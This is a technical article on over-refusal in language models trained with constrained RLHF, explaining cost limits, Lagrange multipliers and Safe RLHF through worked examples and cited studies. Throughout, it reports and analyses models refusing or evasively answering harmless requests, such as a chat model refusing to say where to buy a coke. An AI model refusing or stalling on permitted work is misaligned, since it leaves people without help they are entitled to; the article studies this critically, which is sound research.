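# Over-refusal and the helpfulness–harmlessness frontier under conservative cost limits

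## Cost limits, multipliers and refusals in language model fine-tuning

Over-refusal is a language model's refusal to answer a harmless request. It is a common side effect of training a model to avoid harm. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that it could not explain how to obtain illegal substances.

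Refusing requests is the surest way for a language model to avoid harm, but it also makes the model less useful. One family of training methods manages this trade-off by making the model as helpful as possible while keeping a separate harm score below a set limit. A tight limit tends to make the model safer but can also cause more needless refusals.

### Learning from preferences

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, then from a smaller set of examples of good replies to instructions. Preference fine-tuning comes next. People pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to give any reply a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

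If a reward model gives two replies scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first reply scores one point higher.

An assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate datasets at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply; in the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two sets of preferences conflicted and were not merely unrelated. Some early models from the project told users to seek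 therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure, which the team attributed to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, took the separation further by having crowdworkers rank helpfulness and safety separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a reply that sets out a plan is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Annotators who can give only one overall verdict have to weigh the two qualities themselves, and different annotators will weigh them differently. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% for a single overall preference. The gain is modest and comes from one pool of annotators, but the practice has spread. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released 166,800 comparisons that include both separate rankings and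 single overall preferences.

Separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness allow a separate score for each. In the now-standard arrangement, a reward model scores how helpful a reply is and a cost model scores how harmful it is, with higher numbers meaning more harm.

### Two ways to combine reward and cost

Write π for the language model in training, x for a prompt and y for a reply, with r(x, y) for the reward and c(x, y) for the cost. The constrained objective, in the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give it, is

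$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and over the model's own replies, and τ is the cost limit. A lower τ is stricter. The fixed-weight objective has no limit in it and subtracts a constant multiple of cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \nu\, c(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

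With the first objective, the developer sets the highest average harm score the model may have, and training has to find a weight on harm that meets this limit. With the second, the developer sets the weight directly, counting one point of harm as equal to ν points of helpfulness, and learns how harmful the model is only after training.

Both formulas contain a KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from that of the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, it is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that the reference model would rarely produce. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange text that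 scores well but reads badly, because a reward model only approximates human judgement.

To solve the constrained problem, training maximizes the combined score r − λc while adjusting the multiplier λ. When average cost is above the limit, λ goes up and cost counts for more in the next update. When average cost is below the limit, λ comes down, though never below zero. Chittepu and colleagues call the value λ settles at a "shadow price for harmfulness", using an economics term for the rate at which the rest of the objective would improve if the developer loosened the limit slightly. They also prove that the average cost of the best model for a given λ never rises as λ grows.

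A cost limit makes no difference if the best model without it would satisfy it anyway, and λ then settles at zero. If that model would break the limit, the limit is binding, and the best permitted model's cost exactly equals it. A developer who tightens a binding limit by one point must therefore change the model's replies to lower their cost by one point.

Dai and colleagues started from the condition that no reply to any prompt should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead. An average can meet a limit of zero even when one of the replies is clearly harmful. For example, one reply with a cost of 6 and three with a cost of −2 average out to zero. Partly for that reason, they added an adjustable margin, which they introduced on their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024),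 as a way to "overshoot the constraint". A limit stricter than the line between safe and unsafe is a conservative limit. They used a limit of 0 in the first of their three rounds of training and −3 in the other two.

Their implementation also departs from the textbook formula by splitting the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost. Relative to r − λc, the penalty's coefficient is then β(1 + λ)/2, which rises with λ, the weight on cost. A comparison with a fixed-weight run that holds β constant therefore varies both the cost weight and the strength of the KL penalty.

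These formulas are still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same constrained objective and a cost model that the Peking University group released to a very small language model of 70 million parameters.

### Where the zero comes from

A cost limit of zero makes sense only if a cost of zero has a defined meaning, which rankings alone cannot provide. An annotator who judges reply A more harmful than reply B has not said whether either is acceptable. Mathematically, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted ranking for that prompt unchanged.

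So the annotators for Safe RLHF did a second job. They marked each question-and-answer pair safe or unsafe, and a pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. The cost model trains on both kinds of judgement:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

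Here y_w is the more harmful reply and y_l the less harmful one, while s is +1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. Training minimizes this loss. The first term trains the cost model to score the more harmful reply higher, and the second trains it to give unsafe replies positive scores and safe replies negative ones. Dai and colleagues explain the second term by imagining a reply on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Each safety label then amounts to another comparison, between the real reply and the borderline one.

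The zero point therefore has a meaning, at least as a target. Training can miss that target: Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term can push safe replies above zero. The distance from zero mostly reflects how confidently the model separates replies of that kind from borderline ones, so a cost of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a cost of 2. The distance also shifts with the data and the training settings. For instance, Dai and colleagues penalised large scores in their second and third cost models but not in their first, and that penalty alone would shrink the scores.

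If a developer doubles every cost, a limit of zero still allows the same models. To keep other settings equivalent, the developer would have to change a limit of −3 to −6 and a fixed weight on cost from 1 to 0.5. A conservative limit copied from one cost model to another may therefore be much stricter or much looser than it looks.

### Refusals and near-refusals

A tight cost limit can change a model's replies in several ways, and researchers do not always use the same terms for them. In one prompt that Pandit and colleagues used to compare cost models, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The replies below to this harmless request are invented.

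| Kind of reply | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The novelist's question | "I can't help with getting past locks." |
| Evasive answer | The novelist's question | "Every lock is different, and a good scene depends on mood as much as method." |
| Safe partial answer | The novelist's question | An account of how the pins work and what the character would feel and hear, with a plain statement that it leaves out step-by-step technique |
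| Justified refusal | "How do I get through my neighbour's lock tonight without leaving marks?" | "I can't help with getting past locks." |

An over-refusal and a justified refusal have identical wording, so only the request distinguishes them, and no refusal of the novelist could be justified. This is why Röttger and colleagues paired harmless prompts with similar but harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) calls such harmless prompts "lexically unsafe but semantically safe".

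Evasive answers are harder to identify than open refusals because they don't explicitly decline the request. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts, though the paper also counts open refusals as evasive. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the category "partial compliance" for replies that are vague or incomplete but state no refusal, including general information that a user could still find useful. In its study of 480 participants, partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The paper also found that current reward models undervalue partial compliance.

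A safe partial answer works only if it gives the user substantive help. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to give high-level guidance where full detail could be dangerous, and to refuse only when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. On a harmless request like the novelist's, a partial answer still loses some helpfulness with no gain in safety, but it loses far less than the other two responses.

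Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify replies by what they actually provide, because some contain a refusal but answer anyway, and others promise an answer but don't give one.

### The frontier

Among the models that a given training set-up could produce, the frontier is the set of trade-offs at which helpfulness cannot rise without harmfulness rising too. Many models fall short of it because another model is more helpful and no more harmful. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is near the low-harmfulness end of the frontier. Bai and colleagues, in their work on constitutional AI, call such an assistant harmless but completely useless.

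Loosening the cost limit, or lowering the weight on cost, moves a model along the frontier, making it more helpful but also more harmful. Moving the frontier outward means getting more helpfulness at the same level of harm, which requires a change to the set-up, such as better labels or a more capable starting model. The constitutional AI experiments seemed to move it outward. Models with 52 billion parameters, trained on an AI's judgements of harm, were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgements. However, the raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the result depends partly on that instruction.

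Training uses learned scores for reward and cost, so a model can be on the reward–cost frontier and still refuse requests that any person would call harmless. Measured harm may fall only because the model refuses more of everything, so *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately.

Researchers disagree about what a developer should change when a conservative limit leaves a model refusing harmless requests, and about whether constrained training reaches better trade-offs than a fixed weight or only picks a point on the same curve. Dai and colleagues favour a multiplier that adapts during training, because it decreases once the model meets its limit and so avoids pushing for more safety than the developer asked for. The mathematics of Huang and colleagues supports the latter view of constrained training, on which a constrained solution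 is also the solution for some fixed weight, and over-refusal depends on which point on the frontier the developer chooses. Others would keep the limit strict or tighten it and accept some extra refusals, because Safe RLHF, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Pandit and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, would change the scores and the data behind them so that training stops treating harmless replies as harmful.

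## How a tight cost limit turns into refusals

A model in training can lower its average cost by refusing harmful requests. If its average cost is still above the limit once it refuses all of them, it has to change how it replies to harmless requests. When the cost model assigns a lower cost to refusals than to harmless answers, refusing some harmless requests is one way to meet the limit.

### A worked example

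The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 80% of the training prompts are harmless and 20% are harmful. The cost model assigns −2 to answering a harmless prompt, +6 to answering a harmful one and −8 to any refusal. Answering earns 4 more points of reward than refusing, even when the prompt is harmful, because the reward model scores helpfulness without regard to safety.

A model that answers everything, including every harmful request, has an average cost of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so it already meets a limit of 0. A model that refuses only the harmful prompts has an average cost of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−8) = −3.2. The developer wants the second model, but a limit of 0 does nothing to produce it, so the developer has a good reason to set a stricter limit.

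Suppose the developer sets the limit at −5. Refusing a harmless prompt reduces its cost by 6, from −2 to −8. If the model refuses a fraction f of the harmless prompts, its average cost falls by 0.8 × 6 × f, or 4.8f. The average must fall by 1.8 to get from −3.2 to −5, so f = 1.8/4.8 = 37.5%. The model must therefore refuse three in every eight harmless prompts, and those refusals prevent no harm. At a limit of −8 it would have to refuse everything, and no model could meet a stricter limit.

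The model stops answering harmful prompts first because refusing them reduces cost the most for each point of reward lost. Any refusal loses 4 points of reward, but it lowers cost by 14 points on a harmful prompt and only 6 on a harmless one. If the multiplier λ is the weight on cost, refusal becomes the better choice for a harmful prompt when 14λ exceeds 4 (λ ≈ 0.29) and for a harmless prompt when 6λ exceeds 4 (λ ≈ 0.67). Between these two values of λ, the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one.

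The developer can't easily tell in advance that −3.2 is the right limit here, because it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the scores. If half the prompts were harmful, refusing only those would give an average of exactly −5, so a limit of −5 would cause no over-refusal. If only 10% were harmful, the same limit would require the model to refuse 44% of harmless prompts.

### The best policy for a given weight

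So far the example has left out the KL penalty. With the penalty included, the best model for a fixed λ has an exact formula. Take a single prompt and write s(y) for the combined score r(x, y) − λc(x, y) of a reply y. Training looks for reply probabilities q(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\,s(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

while adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so s(y) − β ln(q(y)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for q gives

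$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z_λ(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove this form, and Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues build on it too. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, rearrange it to express a reply's cost through the model's own probabilities, which lets them train on cost comparisons without a separate cost model.

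According to the formula, training only reweights replies that the reference model could already give. With just two possible replies, an answer and a refusal, the odds of refusing are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((−4 + λΔ)/β). Here Δ is the cost that a refusal saves: 14 on a harmful prompt and 6 on a harmless one. Suppose that β = 1 and that the reference model refuses 5% of prompts of either kind. The best policy then looks like this:

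| λ | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | −0.41 |
| 0.6 | 81% | 3% | −2.83 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 10% | −3.66 |
| 1.07 | nearly 100% | 37.5% | −5.00 |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 99% | −7.97 |

The last column gives the limit that corresponds to each weight. A developer who sets a limit of −5 gets λ = 1.07 and the same 37.5% as before. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1.07 removes only the last 1% or so of harmful answers but adds 27 percentage points of needless refusals. The KL penalty also prevents the clean separation of harmful and harmless prompts seen in the simpler example. At a limit of −3.2, the best model refuses about 91% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones.

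A smaller KL coefficient makes the change much more abrupt. With β = 0.1, the base value in the Safe RLHF experiments, the model in the example refuses 28% of harmless prompts at λ = 0.70 and 89% at λ = 0.75. Small errors in λ can then cause a large loss of helpfulness or a large amount of excess harm. Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on both that grow exponentially with the error in λ divided by β.

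The formula multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing, so the result also depends on how often that model already refuses. Dai and colleagues used the model from each round of training as the reference model for the next, so any refusals learned in one round carried over into the next round's baseline. In the example, three rounds at a constant λ of 0.8 would raise refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 10%, then 21%, then 37%. An adaptive multiplier would limit this build-up if the cost limit stayed the same, because λ would fall towards zero in any round that began with the limit already met. But Safe RLHF tightened its limit after the first round.

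Real harmless prompts don't all have the same cost. Suppose a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model gives a good answer 0 instead of −2 because the subject sounds risky. A refusal then lowers the cost by 8 points instead of 6. At λ = 0.8, the model would refuse this question 37% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary harmless question. Among harmless requests, the model most often refuses those that resemble harmful ones and those where a full answer earns little extra reward.

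The same arithmetic can produce evasive answers. Suppose the model can also give harmless prompts a vague answer, which costs −5 and earns 1 point less reward than a full one. Without the KL penalty, the vague answer scores higher than the full answer once λ passes 0.33, and a refusal scores higher than the vague answer only once λ passes 1. The model could then meet a limit of −5 by giving vague answers to 75% of harmless prompts, losing half as much reward as it would by refusing 37.5% of them. An evaluation that counted only open refusals would show no over-refusal in this model.

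The formula also assumes that the model can adjust its replies to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its replies to others. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this effect for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. It defines a margin for each harmless prompt as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful answer. It then proves that a small training step on harmful prompts raises this margin when the parameter update points partly in the same direction as one that would favour refusing the harmless prompt. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but that also updates shared parameters, so over-refusal in a real model could be worse than the table suggests for the same λ.

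### When refusals do not score lowest

The mechanism works only if a refusal has a lower cost than a harmless answer. If refusals scored −2, the same as harmless answers, refusing a harmless prompt would not lower the cost. λ would then have no effect on the odds of refusing harmless prompts, and the model would refuse 0.1% of them however large λ became. It would still learn to refuse harmful prompts, because each refusal would lower the cost by 8 points. If refusing a harmless prompt had a higher cost than answering it, raising λ would reduce over-refusal.

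Without the assumption, however, a strict limit may be impossible to meet. If refusals score −2, no mixture of answers and refusals can bring the average below −2, so even refusing every request would not meet a limit of −5. Training would keep raising λ, and the model would shift towards any other kind of reply that scored lower, such as an answer padded with warnings.

Refusals and harmless answers are both labeled safe, so the safety labels alone give no reason to expect refusals to score lower. The rankings can separate them, because annotators must still say which of two safe replies is less harmful. In Dai and colleagues' serial-killer example, the less harmful reply is the refusal. If the cost model learns to associate low cost with the wording of refusals, regardless of whether the request was harmful, it will give a refusal a low score on any prompt. How often real cost models do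 this depends on their training data and has to be measured.

### How the multiplier moves during training

Training has to find λ while the model itself is changing, and the path that λ takes can cause refusals of its own. With the usual rule, which Huang and colleagues describe in their account of earlier methods, each update adds a fixed multiple of the excess cost to λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, calls this a slow update of the penalty factor. Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ instead:

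$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - \tau)$$

Here α is a learning rate, τ is the cost limit and C̄_k is a moving average of the model's recent costs. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. It also puts an extra factor of λ into the update, because a small change in ln λ changes λ in proportion to its current size. When cost stays above the limit, λ therefore grows faster as it gets larger.

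Each update to the language model follows the gradient of reward minus λ times the gradient of cost, all divided by 1 + λ. The division keeps the steps from getting larger as λ rises. It gives the reward gradient a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so a larger λ reduces reward's influence.

Suppose average cost stays 3 points above the limit, for example at 0 when the limit is −3. With α = 0.04 and λ starting at 1, as in the third round of Safe RLHF, the first update adds 0.04 × 1 × 3 = 0.12 to ln λ, which raises λ to 1.13. The second adds 0.04 × 1.13 × 3 = 0.135, which raises it to 1.29. The table continues the calculation and compares it with the usual additive rule at the same learning rate.

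| Updates | λ under the additive rule | λ under the Safe RLHF rule | Reward's share under the Safe RLHF rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.72 | 2.94 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 6.89 | 13% |
| 9 | 2.08 | 15.8 | 6% |
| 10 | 2.20 | 104 | 1% |
| 11 | 2.32 | about 29 million | practically zero |

For the first few updates, the two rules look similar. By the tenth, the Safe RLHF rule has almost removed reward from the combined gradient. The model is then learning to minimise cost alone, so it learns to refuse if refusals have the lowest cost.

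In a continuous approximation, λ would reach infinity after 1/(λ₀ × α × excess) updates, where λ₀ is its starting value. That comes to 8.3 updates in this case, and the real, discrete steps take slightly longer. The same excess would take about 33 updates with the first-round settings (α = 0.01) and about 17 with the second-round settings (α = 0.04, λ₀ = 0.5). Tightening the limit also shortens the time, because it increases the excess by the same amount.

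An excess that never shrinks is an extreme case. Normally a larger λ brings costs down before λ grows out of control, and Dai and colleagues report no such growth in their experiments. The danger arises when the limit is unattainable, so cost can't fall far enough, or when cost falls late. Cost may fall late because PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, restricts how far one update can shift the model's word choices. The moving average adds more delay, since it can stay above the limit for a while after the cost of the model's current replies has dropped below it. During that time λ keeps rising even though the model is already safe enough.

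The rule can overshoot just as sharply when it lowers λ. If λ had reached 104 and average cost then fell to 3 points below the limit, a single update would reduce λ to about 0.0004. Cost would then have almost no influence, and λ would take about 22,000 updates to return to 1 with average cost 3 points above the limit. These figures are only calculated from the formula, but they show how much a run can depend on the learning rate.

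Gentler rules can also fail to settle. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* with a simple problem in which one variable is updated to raise the product of the two and the other to lower it. When both follow their gradients at the same time, they circle the solution and move a little further from it at every step. The average over all the steps can still be close to the solution, but developers deploy the last model. The KL penalty makes alignment training more stable than this example, but the guarantees for standard methods still generally cover only the average. If training stopped while λ was near the top of a swing, the model would refuse more than its limit requires. Li and colleagues propose updates that use a prediction of the next gradient, which damps the swings.

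A simpler safeguard is to cap λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* confines it to a fixed interval that starts at zero. A Safe RLHF training script posted on Hugging Face sets a maximum of 5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost limit of 0. At that learning rate, if average cost stayed 3 above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to the cap in four updates. With λ capped at 5, reward always makes up at least a sixth of the combined gradient. That does little to prevent over-refusal in the worked example, where the model already refuses 99% of harmless prompts at λ = 2. A cap also weakens the cost limit, since average cost may still be too high when λ reaches its maximum.

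In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues added a training term alongside reward and cost that taught the model to imitate answers from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 ordinary instructions and replies. This term isn't divided by 1 + λ, so it keeps pushing the model towards answering even when reward has lost its influence. Its weight fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third, so the push was weaker in the later rounds, when the cost limit was stricter.

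### How large the multiplier ever needs to be

The λ that training is looking for has a ceiling, as long as some model can meet the limit with room to spare. Call that model π̄ and let ξ be its slack, the distance between its average cost and the limit. Let R stand for a model's average reward minus its KL penalty. Wachi and colleagues give the bound

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R(\pi^*) - R(\bar{\pi})}{\xi}$$

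where π* is the best model that meets the limit and λ* is the multiplier that produces it. The numerator is the reward that the strictly safe model gives up compared with the best one.

The combined objective adds to R a bonus of λ* for every point of cost below the limit. By strong duality, which lets a single weight replace the limit, no model scores higher than π* on this objective. The bonus for π* is zero, because either its cost is exactly at the limit or λ* is zero. The bonus for the strictly safe model π̄ is at least λ*ξ. Therefore R(π*) must be at least R(π̄) + λ*ξ, and rearranging gives the bound.

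In the worked example, a model that refuses every prompt has an average cost of −8, so it has slack at any limit above −8. With β = 1 and the 5% reference rate, the bound works out as follows:

| Cost limit | Slack | Net reward given up | Ceiling on λ | λ actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 4.8 | 5.61 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 3 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| −7 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| −7.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 1.80 |

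Tightening the limit shrinks both the slack and the reward given up. The reward given up shrinks because the best permitted model comes to resemble the one that always refuses. But the slack shrinks faster, so the ceiling rises without bound as the limit approaches −8.

The developer doesn't know R(π*) before training and would have to use an upper bound, such as the net reward of the best model with no cost limit. The numerator then stays at about 6.9 however strict the limit is. The ceiling on λ rises from 2.3 at a limit of −5 to 6.9 at −7 and 69 at −7.9, so it hardly restrains λ when the limit is very strict.

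The multiplier λ can also rise steeply as the limit tightens. When Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from −4 to −4.5, λ rose from 0.6 to 17.4, and no value of λ could meet a limit of −5. Their method picks the best of 20 replies from a fixed model, so it can only choose among replies that the model already produces.

The bound requires that a strictly safe model exists, an assumption known as Slater's condition. The proofs of Huang, Chittepu, Li and their colleagues make the same assumption. Wachi and colleagues explain that it is easy to satisfy in practice because a developer who ignores usefulness can readily obtain a model that will "refuse to generate potentially unsafe answers", and this refusal guarantees that the limit can be met.

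At a moderate limit, that guarantee doesn't require any over-refusal. In the worked example, the model that refuses only harmful prompts has an average cost of −3.2, so it has slack at any limit above −3.2. It fails to meet a limit of −5, and any model with slack at that limit must refuse more than 37.5% of harmless prompts, unless it can give some other low-cost reply, such as a vague answer.

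## The case for a multiplier that adapts during training

A developer who trains with a fixed weight on cost has to choose it before seeing how harmful the trained model will be. In the worked example, the model refused 10% of harmless prompts with a weight of 0.8 and 99% with a weight of 2. Dai and colleagues argue for adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the model is too harmful and lowering it once the model meets the limit.

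### Why the weight might need to change

A model may still answer many harmful requests when it enters this stage of training, so a large weight on cost is useful at first. Once the model has learned to refuse those requests, the same weight acts mostly on harmless ones. If the multiplier then falls, training can return to making answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues warn that a fixed ratio risks "over-emphasizing one objective at the expense of the other".

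With a cost limit of 0, an adaptive multiplier also adjusts by itself when a new cost model changes the scale of the scores, so the developer doesn't have to reset the weight by hand.

However, the multiplier doesn't drop back as soon as the model becomes safe enough. Under the usual additive rule, λ acts as a running total of how far average cost has been above or below the limit. If average cost is 3 points above the limit for 20 updates, λ returns to its starting value only after, say, 20 updates at 3 points below the limit. For much of that second period, the model is penalized more heavily than the limit requires.

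Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this rule as integral control, in which a controller reacts to accumulated error. They traced oscillation and overshoot to integral control and added two terms, one for the current excess cost and one for how fast cost is changing. These let λ start to fall while cost is still coming down. The method set a new record on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, but Safe RLHF doesn't use it.

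### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The main evidence for adaptation in language models is a 2023 study of one 7-billion-parameter model. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful replies. They trained it three times in succession and named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

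In each round, the team generated replies with the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model with an adaptive multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model by hand and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
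| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Training prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Share of prompts unrelated to safety | 27% | 30% | 27% |
| Share of labelled pairs with two safe replies | 41% | 62% | 83% |
| Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Helpfulness also rose. The team scored both qualities with Elo, a chess rating system that turns paired comparisons into points. Human judges put Beaver-v3 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31. On the usual Elo scale, the human figures mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3's reply about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

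These large gains came with a limit of −3 in two of the three rounds, so a conservative limit doesn't have to reduce helpfulness, at least on this cost model's scale and these prompts. Dai and colleagues say that by the third round the model was safe enough for training to hold harmlessness steady instead of optimising it further. Their plots fit that account, since in the last round replies moved towards higher reward while most stayed on the safe side of zero. But the prompts, the cost model, the reference model and the weight on imitating Alpaca's answers also changed between rounds, so we can't tell from these rounds how much of the gain came from adapting the multiplier.

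By the third round, the labels had changed so that 83% of the pairs contained two safe replies. This could have encouraged caution, because ranking such pairs can teach a cost model to favour refusals.

In one published example, researchers asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 offered several, such as maintaining teaching quality, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused, on the grounds that restricting education violates the principles of equitable education. This comes close to over-refusal, because a student preparing for a debate could reasonably have wanted the answer.

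### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also tested adaptation more directly by training models with a fixed weight on cost, an approach they call reward shaping. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and measured how often each model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Training with weights of 5 and above over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and training with weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

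The team's explanation is that λ shrinks once the model satisfies its limit, and they illustrate this with the training curve from the first round. A run that uses a heavy weight briefly and then lowers it might gain most of the safety of a heavy weight without the lasting loss of helpfulness, which no single fixed weight could do.

The team also used the same procedure for every method to choose which version of the model to test. They compared versions saved at different points in training, using learned scores and human ratings on a small test set, and looked for one that had trained enough but had not begun to exploit errors in the learned scores.

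Even so, the fixed weights may have been too far apart to include the best one. The worked example shows how much can change between neighbouring values:

| Fixed weight | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 6% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 28% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 0.5 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 5. In the example, a sweep over their seven weights would miss the useful region around 0.7. An adaptive run that settled near 0.7 would look better than all seven, even though a fixed weight of 0.7 would do just as well. The example is invented, so it can't show that this happened in Safe RLHF, but a finer sweep between 0.5 and 5 would show whether it did.

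The comparison includes only one Safe RLHF result. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the difference between Safe RLHF and a fixed weight of 1 or 2 could partly be chance. It also doesn't repeat the comparison at several cost limits, which would have given a curve for constrained training to compare with the one for fixed weights.

The runs may also have differed in more than the weight. Safe RLHF divides the combined gradient by 1 + λ, and its KL penalty grows with λ. In the published version, the penalty's coefficient is β(1 + λ), which is 1.1 when β is 0.1 and λ is 10. The 2023 preprint used half that coefficient.

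The fixed-weight formula includes neither adjustment. With the same β, a run at a fixed weight of 10 would have a penalty of 0.1 on the same combined score, one-eleventh as strong. Its cost gradient would also be large enough to overwhelm the training term that teaches the model to imitate ordinary Alpaca answers. If the team ran the baseline as written, both differences would push the high-weight models towards extreme caution, whether or not adaptation helps.

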